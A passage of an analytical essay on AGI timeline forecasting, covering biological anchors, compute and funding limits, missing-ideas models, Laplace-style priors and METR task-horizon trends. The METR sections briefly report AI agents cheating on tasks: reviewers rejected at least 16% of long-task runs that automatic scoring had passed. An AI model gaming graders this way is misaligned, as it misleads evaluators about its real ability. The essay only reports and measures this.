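| 10³⁰ | 3.3 | 4.7 years | 0.9 | 0.8 years |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 7.8 | 11.1 years | 5.4 | 4.6 years |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 14.3 | 20.5 years | 11.9 | 10.1 years |

The waiting times are counted from mid-2025. Counting better algorithms as well as computing power, developers should have reached 10³⁰ in the spring of 2026, and Grok 4 was already well past the lifetime anchor. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Either those estimated requirements were too low, or five years of better algorithms reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 243.

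Estimates of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI calls *The least understood driver of AI progress*, vary a lot. Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, settles on about 6.3-fold a year. Over five years, that would make Grok 4's effective compute forty times higher than the threefold rate does. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls, and gets a far higher rate. Matching a known result may be much easier than producing a new one, so the 60-fold rate probably does not apply to progress toward AGI.

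Algorithmic progress was also where Cotra's forecast went wrong. In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison by John Crox. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow tests than on general ability. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image test was easy. Cotra had admitted that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other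 part of the model.

The researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up its own development. When Crox put the newer figures into this version, the result was 2030, nearly the same as the medium-horizon row in the table. Alexander notes that 2030 fits "the current vibes", which is true but doesn't confirm the date, since people's opinions in 2026 could be wrong in the same direction.

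The size of the largest training run may also be a worse measure of progress than it was in 2020. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, it should have passed 2 × 10²⁷ operations by the summer of 2026. A run that large may well exist, since companies rarely publish such figures. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies held back from ever larger initial training runs in 2025, after OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed people. Models continued to improve anyway, and someone who tracked only the size of the largest run would have missed much of that improvement.

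### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the approach is mistaken, whatever numbers go into it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because people don't know how either turns computation into thought.

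In his account, the date of AGI depends on the available hardware, how much researchers know, and how much hardware AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available hardware, but they can barely measure the knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how the hardware requirement falls as knowledge grows. His main example is a 1988 forecast by Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow as he had expected.

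Yudkowsky also attacks the idea that better algorithms reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. If the need halves every two or three years, he says, someone using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo's play with 8 to 16 times its computing power. He finds this absurd because researchers in 2006 could not make deep networks work and had no good way to turn extra computation into better results. He notes somewhat sarcastically that a 2020 report with a median estimate of 2050 fits "Platt's law", the joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away.

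In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. Karnofsky treats the estimate as a soft upper bound. Once developers can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody can do it that way or by any cheaper method found in the meantime. A new method would therefore bring the date forward, and forecasters don't need to guess which method it will be. His essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes the same argument.

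He answered that past forecasts don't fit the thirty-year pattern of Platt's law very closely, and that people who used the report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. For anyone who expects transformative AI around the middle of this century, he argued, that forecast was much better than the usual view at the time, which was that the question could be ignored.

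The upper bound only holds if brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky doubted this, suspecting that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off at about the ability one might expect from a GPT-4. Today's best models are far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also changed how they train them, so this progress doesn't show whether scaling alone would have levelled off. Another problem for Karnofsky's reading is that an upper bound is not a median. If routes that need less computing power are likely, the median should be earlier than the date for the brute-force route. Cotra knew this but still used 2050 as a central estimate, because she thought other considerations, including a general burden of proof on dramatic forecasts, roughly cancelled it out.

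Alexander concludes that events have mostly favoured Cotra on method, because no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and progress has remained measurable in effective compute. But *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands. Yudkowsky was certainly right to expect AI sooner than Cotra's report did, and his AlphaGo example challenged the assumption that later proved most wrong. Measuring the gap in computation is reasonable as long as AI is built in broadly the same way. Converting today's computation into its 2020 equivalent is much less reliable, and small errors in the conversion rate compound every year.

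### Money, chips and power after 2030

A forecast that reaches its target by 2030 needs current growth to last only a few more years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, says the main trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Forecasts with later dates depend on what happens when these trends stop.

Money will probably run short first. The cost of training leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that pace, it would be spending $640 billion a year after two more years and about $2.6 trillion after three, around 8% of the US economy. A single company could spend that much only if AI were already earning enormous sums. *Since the end of (very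 weak) training scaling laws* forecasts that developers can still increase compute 100- to 400-fold over today's best models, and that funding will then mostly level off around 2029 to 2031 unless AGI has arrived.

The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for training compute. Developers can outpace the supply for a while by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If their share was 40%, it can grow at most two and a half times, after which their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

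Developers have also been training models for longer, but training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a model that takes years to train is out of date when it is finished. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs and predicts that runs will stop getting longer around 2027. Without that contribution, fivefold growth becomes 5^(2/3), or about threefold.

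The data centers under construction are broadly consistent with a modest slowdown. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs each month by the end of 2027. Each run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so three months there would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁸, or 27 times Grok 4's total. The fivefold trend would reach about 56 times Grok 4's total by then. Developers could make up the difference by linking several sites or using less precise arithmetic.

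Electricity is less of an obstacle before 2030 than after. The largest data centers are approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and companies can build a site that size in about two years. If the power of the largest site doubled each year, it would reach 16 gigawatts in 2030 and about 500 in 2035, roughly the average electricity use of the United States.

Data may run short too. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that initial training compute will grow only 11-fold between a 2028 model and a 2031 one, about 2.2-fold a year, and that the 2031 model will have a fifteenth of the data it could use. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update had already pointed out that her median model needed 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put the public text available at 3.2 trillion words and word fragments. Video, audio and practice on tasks could fill some of that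 gap.

Governments could also decide to slow AI development, a possibility Cotra's model left out. Another comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that if computing power is the bottleneck, AI is fairly easy to regulate, because chip factories cost billions and are hard to hide.

Suppose that effective compute grows 15-fold a year until the end of 2030, which is generous given these limits, and that spending then stays flat. Developers would reach about 4 × 10³⁵ operations in 2020 terms, well past the medium-horizon anchor. After 2030, only cheaper chips (about 1.5-fold a year, on Epoch AI's recent figures) and better algorithms would increase effective compute. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, developers would reach the long-horizon anchor around 2033 and the evolution anchor around 2039. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms,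 so flat spending could slow algorithmic progress too. If algorithms improved only at the rate Cotra originally assumed, the evolution anchor would move to about 2049.

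## Estimating the gap in missing ideas

A graph of computing power doesn't show whether anyone will know how to use that power to build AGI. Yudkowsky made this objection to Cotra's report, and a 2022 essay on LessWrong gave it as the main reason to expect AGI very late. The essayist used the definition of AGI from a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation: for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. The essayist put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 10% and the chance that it would take over 500 years above 25%, with a median hundreds of years away.

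The essayist's main claim is that LessWrong's users expect AGI soon out of wishful thinking, because most of them want to experience it themselves. The essayist admits that this does not explain why AGI should take more than 50 years. The argument for a late date is that AGI is a mathematics problem rather than an engineering problem. The engineers who built the internet already had most of the technology and had to put it together, whereas someone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could not tell how much work remained. The essayist argued that insights cannot be produced on demand, that a mathematical problem can stay open for 1,000 years, and that a field can spend 30 years on an attractive dead end. Copying the brain offered no shortcut, because biologists could not yet simulate even a worm with 302 neurons.

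Readers objected that AI research had advanced steadily for a decade, and that many of the advances were new algorithms. One reader counted two fundamental changes of method within a couple of decades, deep learning and the transformer (the network design behind GPT-3), and argued that AGI could require two more and still arrive within 20 years. Another thought a median centuries away was overconfident, since it implies near certainty that AGI is not coming soon. The essayist answered that an early median equally implies confidence that AGI won't come late. That is fair, but it means either median needs supporting evidence.

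### How long mathematical problems stay open

The comparison with mathematics can be tested with data from AI Impacts, which recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and resolved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the share of conjectures still open falls along an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, a conjecture has a 2^(−t/117) chance of remaining open after t years.

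| | Essayist's forecast for AGI | A typical notable conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 50 years | Under 10% | 26% |
| Still open after 500 years | Over 25% | 5% |
| Still open after 1,000 years | Not stated | 0.3% |

The essayist was thus much more pessimistic about AGI than the record of mathematics justifies. But that record has biases. The estimated half-life is too short if people remember old conjectures mainly because someone solved them, and too long if they remember mainly the unusually hard ones.

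The essayist's own example, the Riemann hypothesis, was later proved. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and a day later the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859. At the historical rate, the chance of a solution within four years of the essay was about 2%.

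This supports the essayist's premise that nobody could tell how far away the proof was. It also shows why the premise does not imply a long wait, since a proof may be close even when nobody can tell. The historical rate probably no longer applies to mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model made ten mathematical advances, all announced on one day in August. They included solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October, OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to the digest of news and reactions in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

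AI research may not speed up as much as mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but a researcher with a new idea for training models usually has to run expensive experiments to find out whether it works. No program can certify that the resulting model is AGI.

### GPT-3's faults, four years later

The essayist listed six things that GPT-3 lacked and dismissed clever prompting as a brittle way to hide these gaps. The essayist argued that nobody could know how hard the gaps would be to fix until somebody wrote the code. One reader proposed checking the passage in 2025 and predicted that it would age very poorly, as most of it has.

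| What GPT-3 lacked | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concern for whether its statements are true | Partly fixed: developers train models to be accurate, but they still make confident errors |
| Extra computation for hard questions | Largely fixed: models reason at length before answering |
| Memory outside the prompt | Partly fixed: prompts can be far longer and agents keep notes, but models do not normally go on learning as people do |
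| Use of tools | Fixed: agents search, run programs and correct their own code |
| Thinking without a prompt | Largely fixed in practice: one instruction can start hours of work |
| Knowledge that it is a machine learning model | Fixed |

Tool use shows how quickly an apparently deep fault can disappear. In 2022, a reader pointed out that a version of GPT-3 could already call a programming language. The essayist called this "pretty cool" but still far behind humans, because the model could not run code, get an error, look it up and try again. The essayist also doubted that this process would fit the way language models work, but programming agents now do it routinely.

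Developers fixed the computation fault without removing the limit behind it. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it cannot do more for a harder word. But it can write more words before it answers, and developers learned to train models to use that extra text well. The essayist thought such workarounds were too clumsy to lead to AGI, arguing that correct answers to hard mathematical problems are simple and elegant. But Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and he says written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

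Truthfulness, which the essayist ranked first, has been harder to achieve. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was asked what the reason would be if language models had disappointing economic value, and he named reliability. He thought that outcome unlikely, but said the models would be worth much less if people had to double-check everything. Lean can check proofs in mathematics, but most office work has no comparable tool.

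The blogger porby saw some of the same limits but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a 2022 entry for the same contest, porby noted that GPT-3 did the same amount of computation at each step and kept no memory of its earlier internal states, yet gave a median date of about 2030. Porby was struck that so limited a design had captured so much of intelligence with so little effort. On the listed faults, porby's reading has held up much better than the essayist's. The essayist did allow that a program without those faults might still lack something nobody had thought to list, and the table cannot rule that out.

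### What researchers think is missing now

Demis Hassabis has a demanding list of abilities that AI still lacks, yet he expects AGI soon. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and in October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In June he had said three to five years. He sees hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones. His predicted date has moved less than the shorter estimate suggests, because he also said three to five years in early 2025. That estimate pointed to 2028–2030, and the new one points to late 2028 or 2029.

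Hassabis thinks the main thing AI lacks is original thought. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes his "Einstein test", in which an AI receives only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and must work out what Albert Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Hardly any human could pass, so the test sets a much higher bar than doing most people's jobs. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the surviving text from before 1901 is a small fraction of what today's models are trained on.

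The Riemann proof is probably the best evidence so far that AI can help produce original ideas, but Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for months. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Torres's digest, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Until mathematicians understand the proof, they will not know how much of it is new and how much is an extraordinary combination of existing work.

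Others disagree about what is missing. LeCun still thinks AI needs an understanding of the physical world, and in 2024 he thought developing the new techniques might take as little as five or six years. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people, and expected a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, thinks language models mostly recombine what they have seen and that the industry's focus on them has delayed AGI by five to ten years, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Gary Marcus, one of GPT-3's early critics, wants to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols.

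These people agree that something is missing, yet several expect it within a decade or so. The claim that AGI needs new ideas is therefore a weaker argument for a distant date than it appears.

### A survey about scaling, without a date

The most widely quoted evidence that AGI needs new ideas is a survey of 475 researchers by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. AAAI president Francesca Rossi, who also took part in Hanson's survey, chaired the panel of 24 researchers, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

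*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Academics can rarely afford to train the largest models, so they may know less about what scaling achieves, or be freer to doubt it. But even a representative sample would not have produced a date for AGI, because the panel asked whether one route would work, not how long the alternatives would take.

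Suppose three researchers each give scaling alone a 10% chance of producing AGI within ten years. If scaling fails, the first expects AGI to need one new idea, with an average wait of 5 years. The second also expects one idea, but with an average wait of 50 years. The third expects twenty ideas, with 50 years between them. If an idea is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−t/w), where w is the average wait. For the first researcher, the chance of AGI within ten years is

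0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − e^(−10/5)) ≈ 88%

The second researcher's chance is 26% and the third's is barely above 10%. All three would answer that scaling is unlikely to lead to AGI.

The answers also depend on what "current approaches" means. Since the survey, developers have put much more effort into training models to reason and to work as agents. If that counts as a new approach, the 76% of respondents could be right and AGI could still arrive soon through methods that journalists would describe as scaling.

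### Counting the missing ideas

To get a date, a forecaster needs the number of missing ideas and the rate at which researchers find them. If researchers find them one after another, the average wait is the number of ideas multiplied by the average time between them.

| Missing ideas | One every 5 years | One every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 100 years |
| 6 | 30 years | 300 years |
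| 20 | 100 years | 1,000 years |

The middle row is a guess by the programmer John Carmack, which the 2022 essayist cited. If six ideas are missing, they would have to arrive roughly 50 years apart to match the essayist's median of hundreds of years. The reader who counted deep learning and transformers assumed about ten years between ideas, so six ideas would take 60 years and two would take 20.

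The number of ideas also affects how uncertain the date is. If discoveries come at random but at a steady average rate of one every 5 years, two ideas have a 26% chance of arriving within 5 years, half the average time, and a 9% chance of taking more than 20. Twenty ideas have only about a 0.3% chance of arriving in half their average time, which is 50 years. These figures illustrate Hanson's point about lumpy progress.

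The multiplication assumes that researchers find ideas in sequence. If twenty groups work on twenty separate problems, and each needs 50 years on average, the last group finishes after about

50 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/20) ≈ 180 years

This is far less than 1,000 years. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, since some ideas only make sense after others. The rate would also rise if AI systems learn to invent AI methods.

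Nobody has an agreed way to count ideas. One sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum named six unsolved problems, including planning, learning from video and learning continuously. Someone else could treat continuous learning as three problems, or as a product feature. Splitting every idea into three doesn't change the forecast if the forecaster splits past discoveries the same way, because the count and the rate both triple. But a forecaster who divides the remaining work into small ideas and counts only great breakthroughs in the past will get a date that is much too late. Doing the reverse gives a date that is much too early. The sceptic declined to choose a rate, and concluded that AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years but that nobody could say whether it was 30 years away or 120.

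### Multiplying the chances of many steps

A forecaster can choose a deadline and estimate the chance of completing each required step by then, which removes the need to estimate the rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this with ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their target is AI that does most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043, on a scale large enough to transform the economy. They estimate each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have succeeded.

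| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
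| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%, even though most of the steps look fairly likely individually. If every step had an 80% chance, the product would still be only 11%.

Only the first two steps are about missing ideas. The two people who put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 1% therefore gave the main inventions a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of existing by then. The rest of their pessimism concerns price, robots, factories and politics. The lowest figure in the table, 16% for running costs, depends on their estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least ten thousand times Cotra's central figure.

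The usual objection is that the steps are not independent. Suppose each of ten steps has a 58% chance, which gives a product of 0.4% if they are unrelated. Now suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is generally fast, in which case each step has a 90% chance, or generally slow, in which case each has 26%. The average for each step is still 58%, but the chance of all ten is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.26¹⁰ ≈ 17%

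This is forty times higher, because success at one step is evidence of being in the fast world, where the others are likely too.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer, but say their figures already account for the connections between the steps. For example, they would give much lower odds for chip production in a world that was not on the way to AGI. They also argue that some connections make success less likely, since governments that see AGI coming may regulate it or go to war over it. Their method is valid if the conditional probabilities are right, but these are hard to estimate. The fifth step, for instance, has to be judged as it would look in a world where the first four had succeeded. People tend to judge it from the world they know, which makes the product too low.

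### Forecasting without counting anything

A forecaster who distrusts every list of steps can start from the bare fact that researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and that before anyone tried, every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If p were known, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

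∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

The chance of m more failures after n failures is the chance of n + m failures divided by the chance of n:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 70 years of failure, the probability of going another m years without AGI is 71 ÷ (71 + m). For the next ten years it is 71 ÷ 81, or 88%, which leaves a 12% chance of AGI. The probability falls to 50% when m is 71, so the median wait is 71 years. There is a 5% chance of waiting more than 1,349 years. The probability falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite.

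Tom Davidson, who later extended Cotra's model, examined this rule at Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He points out that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for the early years, because it implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%.

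Davidson's remedy is to choose a sensible chance for the first year, based on how long comparable projects have taken. If that chance is 1 in N, his preferred version changes the formula to

(N − 1 + n) ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. A larger N means the forecaster expected AGI to be hard from the start, so each further year of failure is less surprising and changes the forecast less.

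| Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI in the next 10 years, after 70 failures | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 71 years |
| 1 in 50 | 8% | 119 years |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1,069 years |

Davidson's central choice is 1 in 300, and he considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. He looked at four kinds of comparison, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was seriously trying to build, which suggested 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, and mathematical conjectures, which suggested about 1 in 170, matching AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

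Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. When Davidson counted researchers' years of work instead, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Counting increases in computing power gave 15%. He averaged these approaches, gave less weight to those on which AGI would have been likely before 2021, and allowed some chance that AGI is impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

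He also tested what happens if AGI requires many separate achievements. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, requiring 100 achievements instead of one raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%. This is because requiring many achievements makes success in the first few decades very unlikely, so more of the fixed probability falls in later decades. The model does not assume that any particular number of achievements is still missing, and needing many would point to a distant date only if most of them were still to come.

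Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI already is, and presents his result as a starting point to adjust. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026, the omission may well make them too low. When the model counts calendar years, it treats 2026, when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, as another year of failure to develop AGI, with the same weight as 1974.

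## Estimating the gap in task length and test scores

Davidson's model ignores what AI can already do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how technology optimists have used METR's chart of the trend to argue that AGI is close. The chart, however, covers only programming and AI research tasks.

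### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. A model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a success criterion that a computer can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, since √(1 × 4) = 2. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

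METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. For a task of length t, the curve can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which p equals 0.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. These give a k of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete an eight-hour task about 26% of the time.

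Success varies a good deal among tasks of similar length, which the curve does not show. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the whole curve tilts.

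### The newest figures

| Model | Reported | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The work-week figure comes from press coverage of that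 update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

The estimated doubling time also varies with the period and the tasks. The historical figure is about 210 days, but *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set, and this change alone reduced its estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89. By October the estimate was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. This is roughly consistent with the 4.1 doublings between GPT-5's horizon and a 40-hour week, since the two reports were about 15 months apart, which gives about 3.7 months per doubling.

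### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant,

years left = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

with the doubling time in years. Take 3.1 hours as the best public model's 80% horizon in May 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is then log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 5.75 doublings away.

| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings | Wait at 210 days each | Wait at 135 days | Wait at 110 days |
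|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 5.75 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 5.4 years | 3.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Career (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | 8.4 years | 5.4 years | 4.4 years |

Steady exponential growth makes very different requirements for AGI look near. A career-long time horizon is about 480 times as long as a horizon of one work-month, but takes only about two and a half times as long to reach. If the horizon doubles every 135 days, someone who thinks AGI needs a one-month horizon expects it in mid-2028, and someone who thinks it needs a career-long horizon expects it in late 2031.

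For the same reason, errors in the present horizon matter less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 135-day rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time too.

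Requiring higher reliability has a larger effect. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On GPT-5's curve, the 98% horizon is about 70 seconds, which is 4.4 doublings below the 80% horizon. Requiring 98% instead of 80% would therefore add 1.6 years to the timeline if the horizon doubles every 135 days, or 2.5 years if it doubles every 210. These figures extrapolate the curve further than the data support. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

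The calculation assumes that the trend will last. Say the next doubling takes 135 days. If each later doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, models would reach month-long, year-long and career-long tasks in about 3.4, 8.3 and 25 years. If each instead takes 10% less time, they would reach tasks of any length within 3.7 years.

METR thinks there is a good argument that growth in the time horizon will eventually accelerate, because an AGI would presumably have an infinite horizon. A person who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a three-year one, so at some point extra length stops adding difficulty. But METR has little data on how fast the doubling time will shrink, and in the AI Futures Project's model, changing that assumption can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

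Nobody knows exactly what a very long horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might need regular feedback from a manager to do a three-year project, or it might do the project alone. METR says there is "no right answer" about which is true, because none of its tasks involves a conversation with a human.

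### Is every doubling the same size?

The formula treats the step from 3 minutes to 6 as equal to the step from 30 hours to 60. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by letting the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI take any smooth shape. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth therefore required little improvement in AI ability. But the relation was close to a straight line outside that range, and GPT-5 was already past 30 minutes, so the flat stretch cannot explain the fast growth since then.

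The blog post *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two more successes could considerably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which companies deliberately train their models to do. METR largely accepts the point about training, since any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training. Cheating adds to the problem. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

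Evidence from other tests supports the trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the method to an unrelated set of machine learning problems and found a doubling time of about five months, though a language model estimated how long the problems would take humans. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), thinks METR's trend line is clear enough to suggest that it measures something real, but notes that all the tasks were automatically scored, which is the kind of task on which current training works best.

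### The Epoch Capabilities Index

All tests share METR's problem of tasks becoming too easy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions from early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% about a year later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Once scores approach 100%, researchers have to write a harder test, and there is no obvious way to compare scores on the two.

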